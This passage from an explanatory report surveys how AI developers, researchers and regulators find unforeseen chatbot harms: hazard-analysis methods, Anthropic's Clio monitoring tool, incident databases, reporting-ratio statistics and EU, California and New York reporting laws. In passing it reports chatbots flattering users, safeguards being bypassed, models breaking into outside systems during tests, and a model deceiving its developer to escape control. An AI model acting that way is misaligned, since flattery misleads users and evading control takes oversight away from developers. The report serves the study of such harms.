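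Trials are best suited to fairly common problems, such as dependence or lost sleep. Questionnaires cover only what their writers thought to ask, so researchers would need open-ended interviews to find unlisted harms. Ideally, they would also interview participants' families, since people may not notice changes in themselves.

Companies could reserve long trials for major product changes, such as a new memory feature, and use simulated conversations for routine updates. Developers may update their models too often to run a four-week trial each time. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than six weeks after the previous update, so a trial of that length would have taken up most of the interval.

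### Would they have caught known harms?

The table gives rough judgements on whether a competent team could have found two harms that later occurred.

| Method | ChatGPT flatters its users | Chatbot-written stories swamp a magazine |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Probably, if the team listed agreement as an attribute | Only if the team studied the magazine too |
| Fishbone | Only after someone named flattery as a harm | Only after someone named overload as a harm |
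| FMEA | Possibly, as a fault in the reward signal | Unlikely, since every component works |
| STPA | Probably, since user ratings are misleading feedback | Only if the diagram included the magazine |
| Scenario writing | Possibly | Probably, if editors took part |
| Open-ended red teaming | Probably, since OpenAI's own testers felt something was off | Unlikely, since each story looks harmless |
| Trial lasting weeks | Probably | No, since the trial would be too small |

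Judgements that a harm could have been foreseen are weak evidence, because anyone who makes them already knows what happened. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), for example, built tests from documented cases of harm, including suicides and psychotic episodes, and evaluated 157,054 conversation turns across four language models. The models did badly with both indirect signs of distress and extreme crises. The tests are a good way to check whether known harms could recur, but they cannot show that anyone would have thought of those harms beforehand.

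Writing predictions down is one guard against hindsight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that people who make safety decisions record a prediction and their confidence in it before each red-team result arrives. It also proposes testing whether they notice two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. In another exercise, they spend 90 minutes applying guidewords from hazard and operability (HAZOP) studies, without automated help, to look for objections that nobody has recorded.

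A developer could test a whole method in a similar way. Before launch, one team would use STPA to list possible harms, and another would spend the same number of hours making a list with a checklist. Both teams would seal their lists, and a year later outsiders would compare them with the harms that had occurred. If the STPA team predicted 100 specific harms and eight occurred, its hit rate would be 8%. If 12 new harms appeared in total, the team would have predicted two-thirds of them. The outsiders would have to reject predictions too vague to be proved wrong. They would also have to count separately any harms that the developer had prevented because of the list, or the most useful predictions would count as false alarms.

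### From a long list to a decision

Open-ended methods are often, and fairly, criticized for suggesting more risks than anyone can investigate. A language model can list hundreds of possible harms in minutes, while a single trial takes weeks. Several methods therefore include ways to prioritize risks.

FMEA's risk priority number is the simplest ranking method. It multiplies scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, so it can rank a minor problem above a fatal one. A fatal failure that is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 1 × 4 = 40, while a minor annoyance that is common and hard to detect scores 2 × 8 × 7 = 112. A company using this ranking would need a separate rule for deaths. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* instead has assessors place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, and record their reasons.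 *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) had people rate model-written scenarios for severity, plausibility, magnitude and effects on vulnerable groups. People outside the developer's staff could also give ratings like these.

Campos and colleagues suggest triaging red-team findings in several rounds, with more thorough analysis of those that testers confirm to be significant. STPA makes findings easier to group because it connects each unsafe action to a hazard. In the image-generator study, all 22 unsafe actions in the data stage led to one or more of three hazards, so a manager could start with three problems instead of 22.

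Any ranking is least reliable for harms without precedent, because their likelihood is mostly guesswork. It is better to prioritize these by how much work it takes to test for them. A severe harm that a developer can test for in an afternoon is worth testing for even if it seems unlikely. A company that has time for only ten new tests can give the remaining entries to the staff who will monitor the system after release.

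## Studying real use for signs of new harm

After release, people use a system in ways that no tester tried, and evidence begins to appear of some harms that no one had listed. Post-deployment monitoring is the systematic collection of this evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides it into three kinds.

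| Kind of evidence | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Integration and usage data | How much work a model does for employers in each industry | The company that hosts the model |
| Application-level data | What recruiters ask a CV-screening tool, and what it answers | The company that runs the application |
| Impact data | Which applicants stop getting interviews | Nobody by default, so researchers, journalists and public bodies have to look for it |

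Each kind of data is weak evidence by itself. Integration data might show that a few models screen most job applications, but someone would still have to examine the tools' answers to see whether they treat applicants with certain names unfairly, and hiring records to see who was harmed. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link the three kinds, much as the American drug regulator links doctors' observations to data on whole populations.

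OpenAI develops and runs ChatGPT's models and provides the app, so it holds the first two kinds of evidence for that product, but it does not automatically learn what happens to a user after the conversation. The data are more scattered when another company builds the app. Duolingo, a language-learning service, receives the conversations from its GPT-4 product. The model's host also processes these conversations, but the host's customers may expect it not to look at them.

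### How Clio works

Conversations are the most detailed of these sources and the most private. Staff who read them would see users' private information, and no team could read millions of messages a day. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's solution, a tool in which AI models read the conversations and researchers see only summaries. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights.

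Suppose some people have started pasting in their partner's messages and asking Claude whether the partner is lying. Clio would process a sample that included their conversations as follows:

1. A model answers fixed questions about each conversation, leaving out private details. To "What is the user asking for?" it might answer "to judge from messages whether a partner is lying". Software counts simpler things, such as the number of turns.
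2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups the answers. It starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
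5. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
7. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad topics such as "relationships" down to specific requests.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since examined how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

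### Finding uses that nobody had named

A safety classifier is a model that detects something its designers have named, such as malware or fraud, so it would miss the conversations about lying partners, however many there were. Clio's question has no fixed list of answers, so similar requests can form a cluster even if nobody expected them.

An analyst still has to notice the cluster among thousands and realise that it might be harmful. The question used to group conversations also has to be about a feature that would reveal the harm. Grouping by task would probably miss sycophancy, because conversations in which a model flatters people about a poem, a business plan or a diagnosis would end up in three different clusters.

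Clio's published discoveries mostly concern coordinated abuse. In one large cluster, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play. In a third case, investigators found accounts reselling access to Claude.

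Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team examined clusters where its ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

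These results are useful, but every abuse the team names already broke a company rule. Clustering can find unknown cases of known problems, which is easier than finding a harm that nobody has conceived of. Anthropic also used Clio to look for "unknown unknowns" after it let Claude operate a computer in October 2024. The team says this helped it refine its safeguards, but doesn't name a new kind of harm. A later study by Sharma and colleagues came closer to finding one. It found users who called Claude "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic daily decisions, though the researchers had already planned to look for people who treated Claude as an authority.

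Clio is also poorly suited to rare harms. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum and a sample of 250,000, a use must occur in at least one in 5,000 conversations to form a cluster. Severe action distortion, in which people hand over many personal decisions to the AI, occurred in about one in 6,000 of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. A sample of 250,000 would contain about 42 such cases, which is too few. A sample ten times as large would contain about 420 and, at the 2024 price, cost around $1,200 to analyse, but k-means might still merge these cases into a larger group.

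When Anthropic's own safety investigators use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results.

### Three outside teams

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups write their own questions for the tool (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The groups were a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each received results from roughly 250,000 conversations held in April and May. The Stanford and Oxford groups studied the Claude chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, which is used for programming.

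None of the groups saw any conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. The groups were free to publish unflattering conclusions, but Anthropic chose the groups, paid for the analysis and made the final decision on which data to share. According to Anthropic's *Appendix* to the report (2026), the company removed or edited a small share of the open-ended clusters, mainly those that described how users had got around its safeguards.

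| Group | Clusters removed or edited | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question that Anthropic removed entirely because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

Before publication, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. They identified no one, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. That will protect privacy, but unless the samples also grow, it will make rare uses harder for outsiders to find. If the minimum went from 50 conversations to 500, a use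 would have to occur in at least one in 500 conversations to appear in the results from a sample of 250,000.

Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford published their full results in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026). They found that 56% of the tasks they could assess were consequential or high-stakes, meaning that the tasks affected other people, were hard to undo or could do serious damage. Anthropic summarized this as over half of Claude conversations, but 34% of conversations contained no task to assess, so the share of all conversations was about 37%.

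People directed the work in 72% of conversations, with Claude assisting. About half of conversations hit an obstacle, such as a vague request or a false answer, and in 79% of those the user actively tried to fix it. This is encouraging evidence that people don't usually accept whatever a chatbot gives them.

The results for the riskiest tasks are ambiguous. Users mainly reworked Claude's output in 60% of consequential conversations and 52% of high-stakes ones. They mainly asked for explanations in 11% and 21%, respectively. Shao and colleagues describe this difference in one passage as closer scrutiny and in another as a possible weakening of human oversight. Both interpretations fit the data, because a transcript does not show whether someone checked an explanation or trusted it.

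The other two groups have released only early results. The Oxford team found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and to push back when it refused or disagreed. In METR's preliminary results, newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic's page still listed both write-ups as unfinished in early December 2026.

None of the three projects set out to find unlisted harms, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well outsiders would find them. It does show that outsiders can study a company's data without reading users' conversations. But the process was slow, taking about six months from the start of the partnerships to publication.

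### Questions that force an answer

The pilot also exposed a weakness in the method. If the model is asked what Claude did wrong in a conversation and is not allowed to answer "nothing", it will find a fault, however trivial. Suppose that 2% of 250,000 conversations contain a real problem. The model would still report 250,000 problems, 245,000 of them spurious.

The cluster titles can exaggerate further. Anthropic instructs the model to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". This bias makes sense when analysts are searching for new harms, since they can investigate and dismiss false alarms, but it makes the clusters unsuitable for measuring how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will also group the conversations differently.

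Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option or to screen out ordinary conversations first. Sharma and colleagues similarly let the model rate a conversation "none". Anthropic also recommends fixed categories for counting and open-ended clusters for learning what each category contains.

Badly worded questions are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind the answers. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups instead tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users agreed to share them. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories in the real study.

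The Stanford team checked each question against ten WildChat conversations. The model initially agreed with the human labels 56% of the time, and the team revised the questions' wording until the model agreed on all ten. This is a weak test because the revised wording may work only for those ten conversations. Even ten correct answers on new conversations would be consistent with an error rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

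### What other companies report

*Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, of about a million conversations each, with a Microsoft study of 200,000. All three used a model to match conversations to work activities in the O*NET database. This is a good way to track how work is changing, and OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) adds figures by country. But the categories cover only work activities, so they would not show what is happening to a person who talks to a chatbot all night.

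The users a study excludes can matter as much as the categories it uses. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 study left out users under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted and banned accounts, and anyone who had opted out of training. Some of these exclusions had good privacy reasons, but teenagers may be especially vulnerable, banned users are more likely to have misused the system, and some people may have deleted their accounts because the chatbot harmed them.

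OpenAI uses another method that does not depend on a list of harms. AI reviewers look through millions of conversations for signs that something went wrong, according to OpenAI's alignment blog. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's Model Spec. A worsening mood can therefore point to problems that nobody has named, but it is a poor guide to flattery, which tends to improve a user's mood.

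Outsiders cannot check most of these reports. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says, "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines 24,521 conversations from seven public datasets. The conversations are between 5,000 users and 52 models from several companies, so researchers can compare products. But the newest conversations date from 2025, and the people who agreed to share theirs may not be typical users.

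### Following the same people

Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample for each study and does not follow users over time. In the earlier example of the woman who came to suspect her colleague, it might sample her conversation from the second week or the sixth, but it could not connect the two. Sharma and colleagues say they analysed single transcripts because of privacy restrictions.

Researchers can get around this by asking people for their chat histories, which doesn't require the company's permission. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) draws on more than 1.1 million prompts that 2,626 paid American volunteers sent to ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot. With data like these, researchers could see whether someone's requests became more personal or more suspicious over several months.

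People who donate their data can leave out whatever embarrasses them, and a small group of donors will include few rare cases. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimated, a group of 2,626 would include about two such people. Donated data are even scarcer for companion apps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI, and only 145 remained after the researchers removed unsuitable ones.

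### Surveys and trials

Researchers can use surveys to ask about things that conversations with AI seldom reveal, such as sleep, friendships and work. They can also survey people who do not use AI. Surveying the same people repeatedly would show whether heavy users become lonelier over time, though not whether AI was the cause.

Official surveys can be slow. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes a US Census Bureau survey in which 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring someone. The survey collected answers over ten days in June 2025, and the results came out ten months later, in April 2026.

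Companies can reach people faster. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in a study of their hopes and fears about AI, published in March 2026. Anthropic's interview privacy terms allow it to combine people's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. Doing so would link two of the three kinds of evidence, at least for volunteers.

Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether a chatbot causes a change, provided that researchers randomly assign the thing they want to study. The 28-day ChatGPT trial did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of that time. Trials also let researchers ask about private reactions. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal experiment on personalised chatbots, asked participants what they had disclosed and whether they regretted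 it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,080 conversations and asked participants after each session whether their opinions had changed.

A trial must last at least a year to detect a harm that takes a year to develop, and the model may be obsolete by then. People who rely heavily on a chatbot may also refuse to join a trial that could take it away. The remaining volunteers would be people who rely on it less, so the trial could underestimate dependence.

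### Public traces

Court filings, complaints to regulators and health records can reveal harm to people who never used a chatbot, which chat logs would not show. The study of AI use in Californian lawsuits is one example. Such records can alert researchers to a problem nobody had planned to study, but usually only once it is large enough for an institution to notice.

Social media posts appear sooner, but they are better for spotting unfamiliar uses than for estimating how common those uses are. Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026) summarises a *Harvard Business Review* study of nearly 13,000 examples from sites such as Reddit and TikTok, in which therapy ranked first. In Anthropic's 2024 data, the largest use was coding. The two sources cover different products and years, but people are also more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than one that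 fixed a spreadsheet.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it can detect | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering conversations | New kinds of request or behaviour, if they are common enough | Weeks inside a company; about six months in the outside pilot |
| Sorting conversations into fixed categories | Growth or decline in known uses | Weeks to months |
| Donated chat histories | Changes in one person's use | Months |
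| Surveys | Feelings, habits and life offline | Days to collect, up to ten months to publish |
| Randomised trials | Whether use causes a change | Weeks or months, plus recruitment and analysis |
| Public records | Harm to institutions and non-users | After the harm has reached an institution |
| Social media posts | Unusual uses and early complaints | Days |

These methods are still developing. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on three workshops and a literature review, reports repeated calls for guidance on running field studies and monitoring incidents.

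### Use that companies cannot see

Even a developer that runs its own models may not see all of their use. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some business customers' data, and the 2026 pilot excluded business customers. Chat studies therefore reveal least about hospitals, banks and law firms, where a shared error could affect many people who never chose to use AI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a new system that will check for misuse while keeping the data in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers in industries including healthcare, law and finance.

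The gap is larger for open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, called weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. A cloud company that hosts a copy still handles the usage data, but nobody can collect the data centrally when people run the model on their own computers. Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting should therefore cover everyone involved in supplying and running a model, including the companies that build on it.

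Data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, offer a partial view of how people use open models. The North Carolina Chamber of Commerce's *A Study* summarises an analysis of over 100 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in which role-play and creative writing made up more than half of open-model use. Role-play can overlap with companionship, so some of the use that most needs study may be happening on open models, where it is hardest to observe. OpenRouter's figures exclude people who run models at home, who may use them differently.

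Public download counts help only a little in studying real use. Matias and Zhang report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, but a download does not show whether anyone used the tool, or for what. Totals are also a poor guide to individual behaviour. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* notes that outsiders do not know how much of ChatGPT's total output goes to a small group of heavy users, the people most relevant to research on dependence.

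Surveys, donated chat histories and public records don't need a developer's cooperation, so they work for open-weight models too. Researchers could survey people about which models they run at home and how often, and clinicians could ask patients the same questions. But these methods depend on somebody noticing and reporting an effect. They would probably miss a man who talks to a model on his own laptop every night, sees no problem and never mentions it to anyone.

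## Incident reports and legal duties to look for new risks

An incident report begins when somebody notices harm and tells someone else, so reports can reveal problems with products whose conversations researchers can't see, and harm to people who have never used AI. Volunteers and public bodies collect these reports in databases. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to report serious incidents, and a New York law will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws mainly cover sudden, severe events, so developers have no duty to report most of the slow harms described earlier.

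### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) are independent projects. The third database belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| Database | How it collects incidents | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports of the same event | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment involving an AI system |
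| AIAAIC | Staff and volunteers compile cases, mostly from the news | Incidents, and also public controversies about a system |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Software finds news articles, sorts them and groups those about the same event | An event, circumstance or series of events in which AI leads, directly or indirectly, to harm such as injury or a breach of human rights; hazards that could plausibly cause such harm count separately |

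The OECD's phrase "series of events" can cover harm that builds up gradually, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot. But the monitor can find such a case only if a journalist has written about it. All three databases depend heavily on the news, so they contain more about famous products than about obscure ones with the same faults.

The AI Incident Database held 869 incidents in January 2025. Williams and Scurrell cite yearly counts from Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The AI Index has drawn its counts from the AI Incident Database, so the database's total probably passed 1,200 by the end of 2025. The totals in the three databases are not comparable, because each uses a different definition of an incident and different rules for when two articles describe the same event.

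Williams and Scurrell call the yearly counts severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep incidents quiet and the law makes them report only the worst cases. They are probably right, although nobody knows how many incidents are missing. They also see the rise in incidents as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can make it safe, but the counts alone aren't enough evidence for this. Incidents rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 60% in about six months of 2025, so incidents per user may have fallen.

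### How reports can reveal a new risk

When the cause is obvious, one report is enough to identify a risk without statistics. In December 2021, for example, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Reports of a common problem such as insomnia are harder to interpret, because many chatbot users would sleep badly anyway.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with side effects. One tool they use, the proportional reporting ratio, compares how often a symptom appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all others. In this invented example, a chatbot takes the place of the drug.

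| | Reports mentioning insomnia | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other systems | c = 50 | d = 4,950 | 5,000 |

ratio = [a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)] = (20/400) ÷ (50/5,000) = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Insomnia therefore makes up five times as large a share of the reports about chatbot A. To see whether chance could explain this, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval on a logarithmic scale:

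ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))

Here the interval runs from about 3.0 to 8.3, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. A common rule in drug safety treats a ratio as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three cases and passes a simple statistical test. This ratio easily meets all three criteria. The method's main advantage is that nobody had to list insomnia as a risk of chatbot A beforehand.

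### Why a signal is not proof

The ratio compares reports with other reports and takes no account of how many people use each product. It can be high or low for reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot's effect on sleep:

- **Publicity.** A newspaper article about chatbot A and insomnia may prompt its users to report sleepless nights that users of other products don't mention.
- **Different users.** Suppose that all 400 reports about chatbot A came from teenagers. Suppose also that teenagers filed 1,000 of the 5,000 other reports, including all 50 that mention insomnia. The rate among teenagers is then 5% for both, and the ratio falls to 1.
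- **Repeat reports.** If 11 of the 20 reports are duplicates about the same person, nine out of 389 remain, and the ratio falls to 2.3.
- **Unrelated complaints.** If a billing error prompts another 1,600 reports about chatbot A, insomnia appears in 20 of 2,000. The ratio falls to 1 even though just as many people have lost sleep.
- **A shared fault.** If every chatbot keeps its users awake, none will stand out from the rest.

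Faults shared by many chatbots matter most for the harms in this field, since sycophancy appears in many companies' models. Analysts could avoid this problem by comparing chatbots with other products that people use at night, such as video games.

Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. An analyst who checks 50 symptoms across 40 systems calculates 2,000 ratios. With 95% intervals, about 50 of those ratios would look too high by chance.

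The right response to a signal is to investigate. Analysts would read the 20 reports, remove duplicates and check whether each person's insomnia began before or after heavy use. The company could then run an experiment, for example by switching off late-night notifications for a random half of its users and asking both halves how they slept.

AI incident reports are not yet suited to this kind of analysis. Drug regulators code symptoms with a shared medical dictionary, but no standards exist for AI incident reports, as Matias and Zhang point out. The public databases also merge reports into incidents, which is sensible for a history of accidents but discards the report counts needed to calculate the ratio. Unlike a drug, whose formula stays the same for years, a chatbot can change overnight under the same name, as ChatGPT did in April 2025, so a useful report would have to include the date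 and, if possible, the model version.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. High-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, have separate reporting rules, and the EU has been revising the timetable for them since late 2025.

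The Act leaves the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, developers can use the code to show that they comply, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include risks to public mental health. Signatories must take account of what they know about similar models, and then decide which of the risks they found are systemic.

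This is the clearest duty to look for unlisted risks in the laws discussed here, but it has a large loophole. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A company could argue that emotional reliance does not qualify, because people also become attached to much simpler chatbots.

Signatories must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. They do not need proof that the model caused it, since a reasonable likelihood is enough. The deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

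| Type of serious incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The code also lists sources that companies should check for incidents, including police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A company that follows this advice cannot easily blame a missed harm on a lack of direct complaints.

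### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's governor first signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the final version, signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act closer to California's law. Comparisons of the California and New York laws written before then are partly out of date.

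Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives California's deadlines, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives New York's.

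| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
| If there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours; this also covers serious injury |
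| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases go to an appropriate authority such as the police |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The length of the deadline matters much more for a cyberattack that is still spreading than for harm that has built up over a year, which has no obvious moment of discovery.

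Large developers in New York must also send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert the state to a danger before release, which incident reports from the public would not do. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

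The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident but does not face these penalties.

The new office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026), DIGIT may add reporting requirements by regulation. It could ask for more information about near misses or patterns of milder harm, provided this served the law's purpose of safety and transparency. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes the law's launch but mentions no added requirements.

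The federal government may try to block these laws. A December 2025 executive order by President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI rules, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

### Harms below the threshold

The text of New York's final amendment, which the New York State Senate publishes, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

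- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

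A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. California uses the same figures.

Suppose a chatbot's agreement with suicidal users contributed to 60 deaths over a year, each involving a separate conversation. The developer would probably not have to report any of the deaths in New York, because no single incident led to more than 50 deaths and the chatbot did none of those three things. Under the EU code, the developer would have to report each death to which its model had probably contributed.

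| Harm | EU code | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusion, and the user is seriously injured | Probably reportable | Probably not |
| Many users become mildly dependent | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Chatbot-written filings delay a court for months | Probably not, unless the delay breaches someone's rights | Not reportable |
| Accountants lose the ability to spot forged invoices | Not reportable | Not reportable |
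| Employers' software rejects the same candidates because of their ethnicity | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | Not reportable |

No court has tested these readings of the texts. A California column would look much like the New York one, because the two states' definitions are similar.

Even the 2026 cases in which models broke into outside companies' systems during tests would probably not have qualified under New York's law, as long as nobody was hurt and the damage stayed below $1 billion. A case in which a model deceived its developer to get out might be an exception. Spangler notes that New York announced its first full-time AI overseer after several of these cases, so the law's threshold excludes most of the events that made the law seem urgent.

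With a high threshold, a small office can investigate every report, and developers know roughly what they have to file. But the threshold works best for dangers that legislators have already imagined. New York requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including security and the use of outside assessors. None of the ten is a search for kinds of risk outside the law's definition.

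### What twelve safety frameworks promised

The safety frameworks could fill that gap if companies chose to include such a search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. It separately assessed how companies find new kinds of risk and what they do with them.

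| Commitment | Best score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unknown kinds of risk through open-ended red teaming or a similar process | 10% | All twelve between 0% and 10% |
| Keep looking for new kinds of risk after release | 50% (Meta and Cohere) | Nine at 10% or below |
| Add newly found risks to the company's risk models | 75% (Meta) | Ten at 10% or below |
| Let outside evaluators report without interference | 0% | All twelve at 0% |

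Meta did best on the third item because it allowed for "entirely new risk domains" and promised to design new tests for threats that its experts identified. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, so Meta could miss a weaker ability that still does harm.

Some companies' rules for choosing risks make new ones hard to add. According to the assessment, the criteria published by OpenAI and Meta require a risk to be measurable and its harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". A dependence that grows slowly and people can overcome would not qualify, however many people it affected. Cohere left out some risks partly because studies of them were methodologically immature. Research on newly discovered risks is nearly always immature, so this reason would exclude most of them.

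The scores measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do. OpenAI, for instance, added emotional reliance to its standard tests in October 2025. The assessment was looking for this kind of feedback, but it gave no credit for a test described in a system card. The benchmark is also demanding. SaferAI took it from a framework by Campos and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the assessment, so the team was grading companies against its own proposal. Still, a strict benchmark does not easily explain why all twelve companies scored near zero on the first item.

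The scores also leave out companies that have not published a framework. Six developers, including Mistral, had promised one at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one.

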